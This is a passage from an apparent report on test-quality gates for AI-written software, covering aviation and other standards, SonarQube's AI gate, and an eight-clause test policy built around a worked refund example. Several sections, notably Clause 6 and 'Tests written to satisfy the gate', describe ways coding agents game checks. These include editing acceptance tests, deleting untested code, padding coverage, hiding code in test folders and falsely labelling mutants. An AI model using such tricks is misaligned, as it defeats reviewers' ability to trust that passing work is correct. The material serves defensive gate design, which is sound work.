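Coverage tools need checking as well. An FAA study of three coverage tools found anomalies in all of them. Under DO-330, the companion standard for tools, a company that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it fully by hand must "qualify" the tool by producing evidence that it works properly for its intended use. According to Zaeske and colleagues, a tool measuring MC/DC needs the fourth of five qualification levels, where the first is the strictest.

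*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) distinguishes these verification tools from development tools, such as code generators, which can put errors into the software. A coding agent seems to be a development tool. A company could avoid having to qualify the agent by verifying everything it writes, but would then lose the saving that makes a test gate attractive.

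Qualifying the agent would be difficult, partly because it changes so often. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 lets a company reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, operating environment and requirements, among other things, are the same. If the tool changes, the company has to analyse which evidence still holds and renew the rest. A company that adopted a new model every few months would have to repeat this each time, and doing so would be practically impossible if the provider updated a hosted model without notice.

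The FAA circular also lets companies keep using their approved DO-178B processes for new software, but only if they don't significantly change those processes or the development environment. Replacing programmers with agents would very likely count as a significant change, so a company that adopts an agent could lose this option.

### Cars, medical devices and general security rules

Other industries ask for less specific coverage or none at all.

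| Rule | Coverage measure | Testing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Statement, branch or MC/DC, depending on risk | Units, integration and the finished software | Assessors inside or outside the company, and carmakers buying from suppliers |
| IEC 62304 (medical devices) | None | More extensive for riskier software | Medical regulators or their appointed bodies |
| FDA guidance (medical devices) | Decision coverage as the usual minimum | Depends on risk | FDA reviewers and inspectors |
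| NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | None | Tests for vulnerabilities and security requirements | No official certifier, though buyers may ask for assurances |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | None | Regular security tests and reviews | The manufacturer or an outside body, with national authorities able to step in |

ISO 26262 is the standard closest to DO-178C. *Annotating Control-Flow Graphs for Formalized Test Coverage Criteria* (2024) lists it among the standards that use MC/DC. ISO 26262 grades risk from A to D, with D the most dangerous, which reverses the order in DO-178C. It "highly recommends" branch coverage from grade B upwards and MC/DC at grade D. It does not set a required percentage, but a team that chooses a low target has to justify it.

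For medical devices, IEC 62304 classifies software by the harm it could cause and requires more verification where that harm is serious, but the manufacturer chooses the coverage measure. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2002 general guidance on software validation describes several measures and treats decision coverage as a minimum for most products, though not enough for the most critical ones. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it should expect to explain why.

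The two general rules are about security. The NIST framework is a set of practices recommended by the US standards agency, and each company decides how to carry them out. The Cyber Resilience Act is binding, and its main duties will apply to most products with digital elements sold in the EU from December 2027. Manufacturers can assess their own compliance for most of these products, but riskier categories may need an assessment by an outside body. A program that charges the wrong price for an order of 100 could satisfy both rules, because that isn't a security problem.

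### Thresholds in ordinary practice

Most commercial software falls outside the aviation, car and medical standards, so companies choose their own thresholds. In public guidance from 2020, Google calls 60% coverage of a project acceptable, 75% commendable and 90% exemplary. It also advises against setting one target for every product. It is stricter about individual changes, suggesting 90% as a lower limit and 99% as a reasonable goal. New code is usually easier to test than old code, and its author still remembers what it is for.

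Chromium's default of 70% for changed lines is considerably lower. SonarQube, a widely used program that inspects code and can block changes, has a gate specifically for AI-written code. Sonar's *Quality gate for agentic AI*, the documentation for version 2026.5, lists six conditions, all on new code:

- no new reliability problems, however minor
- no new security problems, however minor
- no new maintainability problems of medium severity or above
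- no new risks from outside software packages (if the customer pays for this feature)
- at least 80% test coverage
- no more than 3% duplicated code

The coverage threshold is the same 80% that Sonar's standard gate has long used, regardless of who wrote the code. None of the conditions concerns who wrote the tests, what they assert or whether they come from a specification. Suite A would meet the coverage condition even though it checks nothing.

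The new gate replaces an older one, which Sonar's *Quality gates for AI code* describes in the documentation for version 2026.1. The older gate had the same coverage threshold, but three of its seven conditions applied to the whole program. Sonar also recommended adding a coverage threshold for the whole program, because AI tools might have written some of the older code. The new gate has no conditions on older code, and Sonar says it is meant to balance protection with development speed. This makes sense for a team whose agents have just started work, but like other checks of changed-line coverage, the gate can miss it when a change breaks older code.

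In an article written for the older gate, Sonar argues that teams can set stricter rules for AI because reaching 90% coverage slows a person down but is "just another prompt" for an agent. This is a fair argument about effort, but an agent can produce worthless tests just as easily. Sonar left the threshold at 80% in the new gate.

The main difference from DO-178C is that SonarQube doesn't require anyone to explain untested code. Under its 80% threshold, a change with 100 new lines can pass with 20 of them untested. Those 20 lines might be the error handling, which agents' tests in open-source projects often missed. DO-178C requires an aircraft team to explain every untested statement, even at level C.

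### Rules that single out AI-written code

Sonar's gate distinguishes AI-written code only in a limited way. A company labels a project as containing AI code and assigns it a gate that the company has marked as suitable for such code. SonarQube then displays an "AI Code Assurance" status. The company can mark any gate as suitable, including one it designed itself. A reply in *Clarification Needed on AI Code Assurance in SonarQube*, a thread on Sonar's forum, confirms that the mark triggers no special checks. A buyer who sees the status therefore needs to ask which conditions the gate includes.

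The same reply describes a feature that tried to detect AI code by matching developers' use of GitHub Copilot with the code they submitted. Sonar has deprecated the feature and plans to remove it. Without reliable detection, a rule for AI-written code depends on people declaring what the agent wrote, and a strict rule gives them a reason not to declare it.

DO-178C, ISO 26262, IEC 62304, the FDA's 2002 guidance, the NIST framework of 2022 and the Cyber Resilience Act set no separate requirements for model-generated tests. Most predate coding agents, but they still apply to AI-written software because the duties they impose depend on the product and its risks. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) takes this view of aviation, where programmers must follow a defined coding standard. It uses an ordinary analysis tool to check models' code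 against such a standard.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* argues that no AI governance instrument yet requires a company to show that an earlier approval still holds after the circumstances behind it change, as DO-330 does for tools. The argument is by analogy and concerns governance documents, not test suites. But a company that approved its test gate while using one model faces the same problem when it switches to another, because the new model may make different mistakes and write different tests.

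An aircraft company can apply the existing rules to model-written tests. The tests would have to come from the requirements, and at level A or B someone other than the tests' author would have to check the coverage. The 2017 circulars don't settle whether a regulator would accept a model as the author or the checker, so the company would need to ask the regulator before relying on the tests.

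## What a test policy for AI-written software could require

Suppose a coding agent adds refunds to the shop's checkout. The change has 200 executable lines and the tests run 180 of them, so changed-line coverage is 90%, and a gate that requires 80% accepts the change. But the change has 25 lines that handle errors, and the tests miss 20 of them. One of those 20 resends the refund request if the bank doesn't answer within ten seconds. If the bank received the first request but its answer got lost, the customer gets the money twice.

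A stricter policy could catch this fault. The table lists eight clauses and shows which ones companies or researchers have tried and which are still proposals. No published study appears to test all eight together.

| Clause | Rule | Already tried | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum changed-line coverage by risk, with error handling counted separately | Chromium blocks changes with low coverage | The separate count |
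| 2 | Minimum mutation score on changed lines | Google shows developers surviving mutants and has studied the effect | Blocking changes on a score |
| 3 | No tests that assert nothing or check only mocks | Researchers have sorted agents' tests this way | Blocking changes on the result |
| 4 | New tests must fail on the old or a broken version | One study checked about 1,000 tests | Blocking changes on the result |
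| 5 | Expected values come from the specification, before the test author sees the code | Experiments on short programs | Use on company software |
| 6 | The agent can't edit acceptance tests, and people approve weakened tests | Hidden and read-only tests, on a benchmark | The approval rule |
| 7 | New tests must pass many runs in a row | Meta ran generated tests five times | A number of runs suited to agents |
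| 8 | Every exemption goes on record | Chromium records a reason | Expiry dates, and no exemptions by agents |

### Clause 1: changed-line coverage by risk

People first sort the program's files by how much harm a fault could do, and the gate applies a threshold to each level. Aircraft and car standards already set coverage requirements according to risk. The percentages below are starting points for a team to adjust, and no study has validated them.

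| Risk | Example in the shop | All changed lines | Error-handling lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal sales report | 60% | 40% |
| Medium | Product search | 80% | 60% |
| High | Prices, payments, refunds | 90% | 80% |

Any coverage tool produces the first figure. For the second, a parser can label each changed line by the smallest construct that contains it. Dipongkor and colleagues used this method to find that tests missed more than 80% of the lines agents added in catch and except blocks. The refund change just reaches 90% coverage overall, but tests cover only 5 of its 25 error-handling lines, or 20%, so it would fail at any risk level.

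The parser misses error handling that looks like ordinary code, such as an "if" that checks whether the bank returned an error number. Most error handling in Go takes this form, so a team that uses Go needs its own labelling rule. The agent also must not be able to edit the list of risk levels, or it could move the refund code to "low".

An agent can quickly write a stand-in bank that refuses payments, times out or returns nonsense, which is enough to trigger most of the 25 lines. The difficulty of producing failures on demand is therefore a weaker reason for not testing them than it was when a person had to write the set-up by hand. Somebody still has to keep the stand-in consistent with the real bank. Where a failure is impractical to produce, an exemption is better than a lower threshold because the untested lines are then listed.

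### Clause 2: a mutation score on changed lines

The tests run all of the other 175 lines of the refund change, so coverage gives no reason to doubt them. The gate therefore creates 60 mutants in the 180 covered lines, since clause 1 already counts the 20 uncovered lines. Four mutants are equivalent to the original, and the tests detect 27 of the remaining 56. The adjusted mutation score is 48%, which means the tests miss more than half of the detectable faults planted in lines they run.

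The best evidence for using mutants comes from Google. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that the company's developers had fixed. For 1,043 of them (70%), the existing tests failed to detect a mutant in the affected lines, and a test added with the bug fix detected it. The existing tests already ran the faulty code, so a coverage report would not have revealed the gap. Mutants would have given developers a warning, but the study doesn't show that they would have responded by writing the right test. An agent may well respond with a test that records the program's current output, as in Suite C.

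Choosing the threshold is harder because mutation scores have no validated absolute scale, as Leith (2026) points out in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*. Individual tests from Django, a widely used web framework, detected 48.0% of the mutants in lines that their own commits had changed, almost the same as the refund change's score. Claude's tests for a tool it had built from scratch detected 53.2%. Whole suites do better than single tests, but the suite for one part of Django still detected only 58.3% of that part's mutants. An 80% threshold chosen because the number is familiar could therefore reject a lot of good work.

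A team can set the threshold from its own history instead. It runs the mutation tool on recent changes that reviewers examined closely and were happy with, then picks a score that most of those changes reach. If that score is 60%, the refund tests would need to detect 34 mutants, 7 more than they do now. A percentage is too crude for changes with only a few mutants, because with five mutants each one is worth 20 points. For those changes, someone should account for each mutant the tests miss.

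#### A procedure for equivalent mutants

The score also depends on which mutants count as equivalent. Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, cite estimates that between 4% and 39% of mutants are. Out of 60, that would be anywhere from 2 to 23, and 27 detections would then give a score between 47% and 73%. If the agent may apply the label itself, 11 false labels are enough to lift the refund change to 60%. The procedure therefore has to keep the decision away from the author:

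1. The tool discards any mutant that compiles to the same program as the original.
2. A model that did not write the change tries to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. If it succeeds, the mutant is not equivalent.
3. If it fails, a detection model gives an opinion, and in high-risk code a person decides.
4. The gate stores the decision with its reason, and cancels it when the code changes. Undecided mutants count as survivors.

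The detection model should only advise. According to Foster and colleagues, Meta's detector had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.47. About a fifth of the mutants it called equivalent were not, and it missed more than half of those that were. Simple preprocessing raised the figures to 0.95 and 0.96, probably because many of Meta's mutants differed from the original only in a comment. At Meta, a wrong label could mean missing a useful test, but at a deployment gate it would hide a known gap in the tests.

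Shu and colleagues found that models trained specifically for the task beat the older methods and took about 0.04 seconds per Java mutant. Models prompted without that training did worse. The comparison used 37 small programs and models that are now several generations old, so a current model may need no special training.

The main drawback is the time people spend reviewing mutants. Petrović and colleagues estimate that evaluating and resolving one mutant takes several minutes. At five minutes each, the 33 surviving mutants from the refund change, including the equivalent ones, would take a person almost three hours. Petrović and colleagues add that a developer cannot work out from a score what to test. The same is true of an agent, so the gate should send back the surviving mutants themselves. An agent can then work through the list in minutes, though a person still has to judge some of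 the results.

### Clause 3: no tests without a real check

Clause 3 rejects any new test that has no assertions or only assertions about mocks. For example, a test can run the whole refund function but check only that the code called the mock bank. That test would pass no matter what amount the code sent.

A text search finds most tests without assertions, and Banik and colleagues suggest that automated checks flag new test files that lack them. But their search mislabelled roughly one patch in eight, so a search alone is too unreliable to block a change. A second check can settle the flagged cases by replacing the program's results with wrong values, as Shi and colleagues did to measure oracle strength, and running the test again. If the test still passes, it did not check those results. This requires an extra run for each flagged test.

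Sometimes, however, the requirement is about the call itself, as when the shop must send each refund to the bank exactly once. A fake is a better way to check this than a mock. It is a simplified but working bank that keeps a balance for each customer. The test can then assert that the customer's balance rose by 135, which catches a wrong amount as well as a second payment. Hora and Robbes found that agents rely mostly on mocks in the narrow sense, while other developers use a wider variety of stand-ins, including fakes. They advise teams to put instructions about mocking in the agent's configuration files. Such instructions take little effort to write, and the gate would show whether the agent follows them.

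A few useful tests deliberately have no assertion, such as those that feed a program thousands of odd files to see whether it crashes. The team can keep these in a separate folder and exclude them from the mutation score and coverage.

### Clause 4: proof that a new test can fail

Suppose a developer repairs the discount function by changing "above 100" to "at least 100" and adds a test with an order of 150. The test has a sound assertion and passes, but it would also have passed before the repair, so it gives no evidence that the bug is gone. The gate can detect this by running the new test against the old program files. A test with an order of 100 would fail on the old version and pass on the new one.

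Leith applied this check to 998 tests. It was passed by 96.6% of Claude's tests, 97.7% of Django's and 95.4% of those from the data analysis library Pandas. Most of the failures resembled the example of the order of 150. In one, Claude had replaced a loose rule for recognising a kind of data with a more precise one, but the test's input satisfied both rules. This clause would therefore rarely stop a change, at least with recent models. It is still worth having because it requires only one more run of the new tests, and because a test that fails the check gives false reassurance about a specific bug.

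In two cases, running a test on the old and new versions of the code doesn't show whether the test is good. If the agent reorganises code without changing its behaviour, a good test passes on both versions, which is why Leith left such tests out. If a feature is new, every test of it fails on the old version because the function doesn't exist yet, even a test that checks nothing useful. In both cases the gate should deliberately break the new version, for instance by making the refund function return zero, and require the test to fail at an assertion.

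A test with a wrong expected value, such as Suite C's, can still meet this clause.

### Clause 5: expected values from the specification

Under the shop's specification, a refund returns what the customer paid. A customer who ordered goods worth 150 paid 135 after the discount. If the agent writes code that mistakenly refunds 150 and then writes the test, it may well set 150 as the expected value. Clause 5 requires a different session, or a person, to write the expected values before seeing the code.

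A finished test doesn't show where its author got the expected values, but the gate can enforce a procedure for writing tests. The test-writing job runs in an environment that contains the specification and the names and inputs of the new functions, but not their code. Each expected value includes a reference to the requirement it comes from. The system stores the tests before it gives the coding agent's change to anyone. If a test later fails, the agent may not change the expected value. Instead, a person checks the requirement and decides whether the code or the test is wrong.

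Tests written this way caught more faults in the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, but a second session of the same model still missed three-quarters of the faults, which were deliberately difficult. For high-risk code, a person should write at least the expected results at the limits, such as the price of an order of exactly 100.

This clause takes the most work because somebody has to write down the requirement and settle the function names in advance. Otherwise, correct code will fail because it uses another name, as happened on SWE-bench Verified. If nobody can state what a refund should be, neither a test nor a reviewer can establish that the code gets it right. This also applies to teams that work from one-line tickets, which will say that they have no specification to test against. Making them answer the question before release saves some of the time that the clause takes.

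### Clause 6: tests that the agent can't change

An agent that has to get the tests passing can do so by editing either the code or the tests. Clause 6 therefore requires that the acceptance tests be stored where the agent has no write permission, and that the gate run its own copy. The same protection should cover the test settings, the coverage settings and the script that reads the results, because one line in any of them can exclude a failing test.

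Zhong and colleagues compared different levels of access to tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero but also made agents worse at legitimate tasks. Read-only access preserved performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but did not stop them from cheating in other ways. A sensible compromise is to let the agent read most of the acceptance tests and hide a smaller set that checks the same requirements with different values.

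The rest of the suite must stay editable, because tests become outdated. For these tests, the gate compares the old and new versions and requires a person's approval if the change deletes a test, removes an assertion, alters an expected value, widens a permitted margin or marks a test to be skipped. Many of these edits will be legitimate. Milanese and colleagues cite a study of six Java programs, which predates coding agents, in which people deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code being tested no longer existed.

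When people are often asked to approve test changes, they are tempted to do so without looking, so each request should be short and specific. A person can judge "Expected refund changed from 135 to 150. Which requirement changed?" in seconds, whereas a list of 40 modified test files takes an hour, and few people will read it. If the agent can't name a changed requirement, the person should refuse.

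### Clause 7: repeated runs

Besides raising false alarms, flaky tests get developers used to rerunning the suite until it passes, which can let real faults through. If the gate allows three attempts, a fault that makes a test fail half the time gets through with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

Clause 7 runs each new or changed test many times before it joins the suite, and rejects it if the results differ. If a test fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, then:

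P(test passes all *n* runs) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Running each test five times, as Meta does, misses 59% of tests that fail one time in ten. Catching more than 95% of them takes 29 runs per test, and catching the same share of tests that fail one time in a hundred takes 299. Running a dozen two-second tests 29 times each takes about 12 minutes of machine time. That many runs is practical for new tests, but not for the entire suite on every change.

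Identical runs on one machine may not expose a test that depends on what ran before it or fails only at the end of a month, so the gate should also vary the order of the tests, the date and the time zone.

Hora and Robbes mention earlier findings that model-written tests can be flaky, but the rate of flaky tests from current agents is unknown. A team would have to decide from its own experience how many times to run the tests.

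This clause could lead to good tests being discarded because the code they test is unreliable. If two refunds sometimes interfere with each other, a sound test will fail now and then, and its inconsistent results are the evidence of the fault. An agent must therefore not delete an inconsistent test, or add a delay to make it pass, until someone has established whether the test or the program is unreliable.

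### Clause 8: recorded exemptions

No set of thresholds suits every change, and people soon work around a gate that allows no exceptions. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026), a paper on testing software built into devices, lists common reasons for leaving code untested. The code may be a safeguard that should never run, the conditions needed to run it may be too expensive or dangerous to produce, or it may belong to a product variant or outside library that the team only partly uses. The paper requires a documented reason for each exclusion, linked to the code concerned. It also advises removing code that can never run instead of exempting it from testing.

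Chromium's coverage gate allows eight categories of exemption, including disabled tests, large reorganisations and coverage that the tool failed to record. Its documentation gives no figures on how often authors use these exemptions or what happens to exempted code afterwards.

An exemption for an agent should name the policy clause, the lines of code it covers, the reason, the person who granted it and an expiry date. It should lapse early if anyone edits those lines. The agent may draft the request but not approve it. The paperwork takes a few minutes each time, which mildly discourages requests.

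Exemptions can become routine. A team can watch for this by publishing how many changes use them, by clause and by project. If a third of a project's changes need an exemption from the same clause, the clause's threshold is probably wrong for that project.

### The decision on the refund change

The gate rejects the refund change under clauses 1 and 2 and sends the agent the 20 uncovered lines and the surviving mutants. To reach 80% coverage of the error-handling lines, the tests must run 15 more of them, which raises total coverage to 195 of 200 lines, or 97.5%.

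The newly covered lines also produce mutants. If they produce 5 more, none of them equivalent, the total to detect rises to 61. Tests that only run the error handling would detect none of the 5, and the score would fall from 48% to 44%. To pass, the tests would have to detect 37 mutants, 10 more than they detected before.

The change can satisfy clauses 1 to 4 and still refund the customer twice. Suppose one of the agent's tests makes the bank time out once, then asserts that the code sent two requests and reported the refund as complete. The change meets these clauses because the test runs the faulty line, detects mutants in it, checks a returned value and fails on a broken version.

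Testing under clause 5 reveals the fault. Another session, which has seen only the specification, writes a test in which the fake bank pays out but its response gets lost. The test asserts that the customer's balance rises by 135, but it rises by 270, so the test fails. A person confirms that the specification allows one refund per order. The agent then repairs the code by giving both requests the same reference number, so that the bank can ignore the second.

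This outcome depended on somebody thinking of the case where the bank's answer is lost. The uncovered error-handling lines could suggest such a case, but the person or model that writes the specification tests can't see those lines. The gate could give the test writer a neutral description, such as "the bank does not answer in time", without showing how the code handles it.

### Tests written to satisfy the gate

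An agent that works towards a threshold may reach it in ways nobody intended. It could delete the 20 untested lines from the refund change. The tests would then run 180 of 180 lines and 5 of 5 error-handling lines, but the checkout would crash when the bank fails to answer. The agent could instead add 200 trivial lines that the tests run, which would raise total coverage from 90% to 95%. Chromium generally excludes test files from its coverage check by their names and folders, so under a similar rule an agent could avoid the check by putting program code in a folder called "testing".

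A mutation score can also push an agent to write tests for unproductive mutants. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* reports that code authors and reviewers at Google often object to a mutant because the test that would detect it would be poor or even harmful. They are free to object because Google doesn't require any change to reach a mutation score. An agent that has to reach a threshold can't reject such mutants unless the team allows it to.

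The same study found that the more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the less likely new mutants in that file were to survive. This suggests that the developers had begun to write stronger tests in general, which is a reason to keep using mutants. A hosted model doesn't retain such lessons from one change to the next unless someone puts them in its instructions.

A team can reduce the pressure by giving the agent specific gaps in the tests to close instead of a percentage to reach. People should also review a random sample of accepted changes, including the tests, for removed error handling and tests tied to internal details. The best measure of the policy is how often faults reach users. If scores rise but those faults do not become rarer, the agent has probably just learned to pass the checks.

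### Whether AI-written code should face stricter rules

On current evidence, agents' tests are not clearly worse than people's. In the Java projects that Milanese and colleagues studied, agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to add assertions when they modified existing tests. Leith's data make it unlikely that Claude's tests fail more than 3.3 percentage points less often than Django's when someone undoes the related change. Milanese and colleagues also cite an older study of 61 Java projects, in half of which fewer than a quarter of the bug fixes touched any test. A strict policy for agents alone would therefore hold them to a standard that many human teams did not meet.

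Caution is still warranted because agents produce more code than people can read, and one model's misunderstanding can recur across hundreds of changes. Milanese and colleagues describe a comparison by He and colleagues of projects that adopted the coding agent Cursor with similar projects that did not. Teams that adopted Cursor worked faster for a while, but their code showed a lasting increase in complexity and drew more warnings from analysis tools. Agents can also write extra tests with little effort, but people then have to maintain those tests, and running them takes machine time.

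A rule based on authorship would also depend on people declaring what an agent wrote, so the rules are better based on risk and review. The thresholds in clauses 1 and 2 would depend on the harm a fault could do, whoever wrote the code. Clauses 5 and 6 would apply in full whenever no person who understands the change has read it. This would include most unattended agent work and any hurried human change that a colleague approves without reading. An agent's change that an engineer has studied line by line would face the same rules as the engineer's own.

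### Faults that would still pass

The refund change could satisfy all eight clauses and still fail in production. The table gives an example for each of the main gaps.

| Gap | Example | Why the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or absent requirement | Nobody decided whether refunds include delivery charges | The tests follow the same incomplete specification |
| Concurrency | Two requests arrive together, both find the order unrefunded, and both pay | Each test sends one request at a time |
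| Load | The code searches every past order for each refund | The test shop has 50 orders, and the real one has millions |
| Security | A customer can request a refund for someone else's order | The missing check has no lines to cover or mutate |
| Live systems | The bank changes the format of its answers | The fake bank still uses the old format |

Google's bug study shows some of what mutation testing misses. Of the 1,502 bugs, 459 matched no mutant. The researchers examined 50 of these by hand and could think of no obvious kind of mutant that would have helped with 23 of them. Some involved subtle changes to settings, and mutation testing could not address mistakes in specifications and protocols at all.

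Other methods can catch some of the faults that a test suite misses. A load test with realistic data would expose the slow search, and a security reviewer would try to refund a stranger's order. Property-based testing, formal proof and staged release are more general.

#### Property-based testing

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the shop, one rule is that the refunds for an order never exceed what the customer paid. The tool generates sequences of orders, refunds and bank failures. When a sequence breaks the rule, the tool removes steps until it has a short example, perhaps one order, one refund and one lost answer. The tester doesn't have to think of that combination, but does have to include lost answers among the possible events. If the tool can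 also send requests at the same time, it may find the double payment from simultaneous refunds.

The rule needs as much care as an expected value. For example, the plausible rule "a larger order never costs less" is false for this shop, where an order of 99 costs 99 and an order of 100 costs 90. An agent that assumed it would reject the correct discount. Random inputs can also miss a fault at a single value, such as the one at exactly 100, unless the tester tells the tool to try the limits.

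#### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every input at once. The developer writes the requirement as a mathematical statement:

for every total *t* ≥ 100, price(*t*) = 0.9 × *t*

A proof tool then tries to show that the code satisfies it. The proof fails for the faulty discount function, and many tools would report 100 as the counterexample. A related technique, model checking, checks every possible order of events in a simplified model of the program, so it is suited to the case of the two simultaneous refunds.

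Writing such statements takes skill, and proving all of a shop's software correct would cost more than most companies would pay. Agents may make proofs less expensive to find, but the statements still need checking, because code can be proved to refund an order's list price and still give the customer 15 too much on an order of 150. A proof also rests on assumptions about the bank and the database that may not hold. Proofs are most worthwhile for small pieces of code with clear rules and expensive failures, such as the calculation of prices and refunds.

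#### Staged release

In a staged release, the new version first serves a small share of customers, perhaps 1%. The team compares its failures, speed and payments with those of the old version, then expands or withdraws the release. Only this one of the three methods uses the real bank, real data and real customers, so it can expose a changed format, a slow search or a requirement that nobody wrote down.

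A staged release finds common faults much faster than rare ones. If a fault affects one refund in 1,000 and the first stage handles 500 refunds, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 refunds. Some harm is also hard to undo. The shop can withdraw the new version in minutes but may never recover money it has sent.

The team must also be able to recognise a failure when it happens. A crash sets off an alarm by itself, but a double refund looks like two successful payments. To notice it, the shop has to compare the bank's statement with its own record of what each customer was owed, and that record must not come from the agent's refund code.
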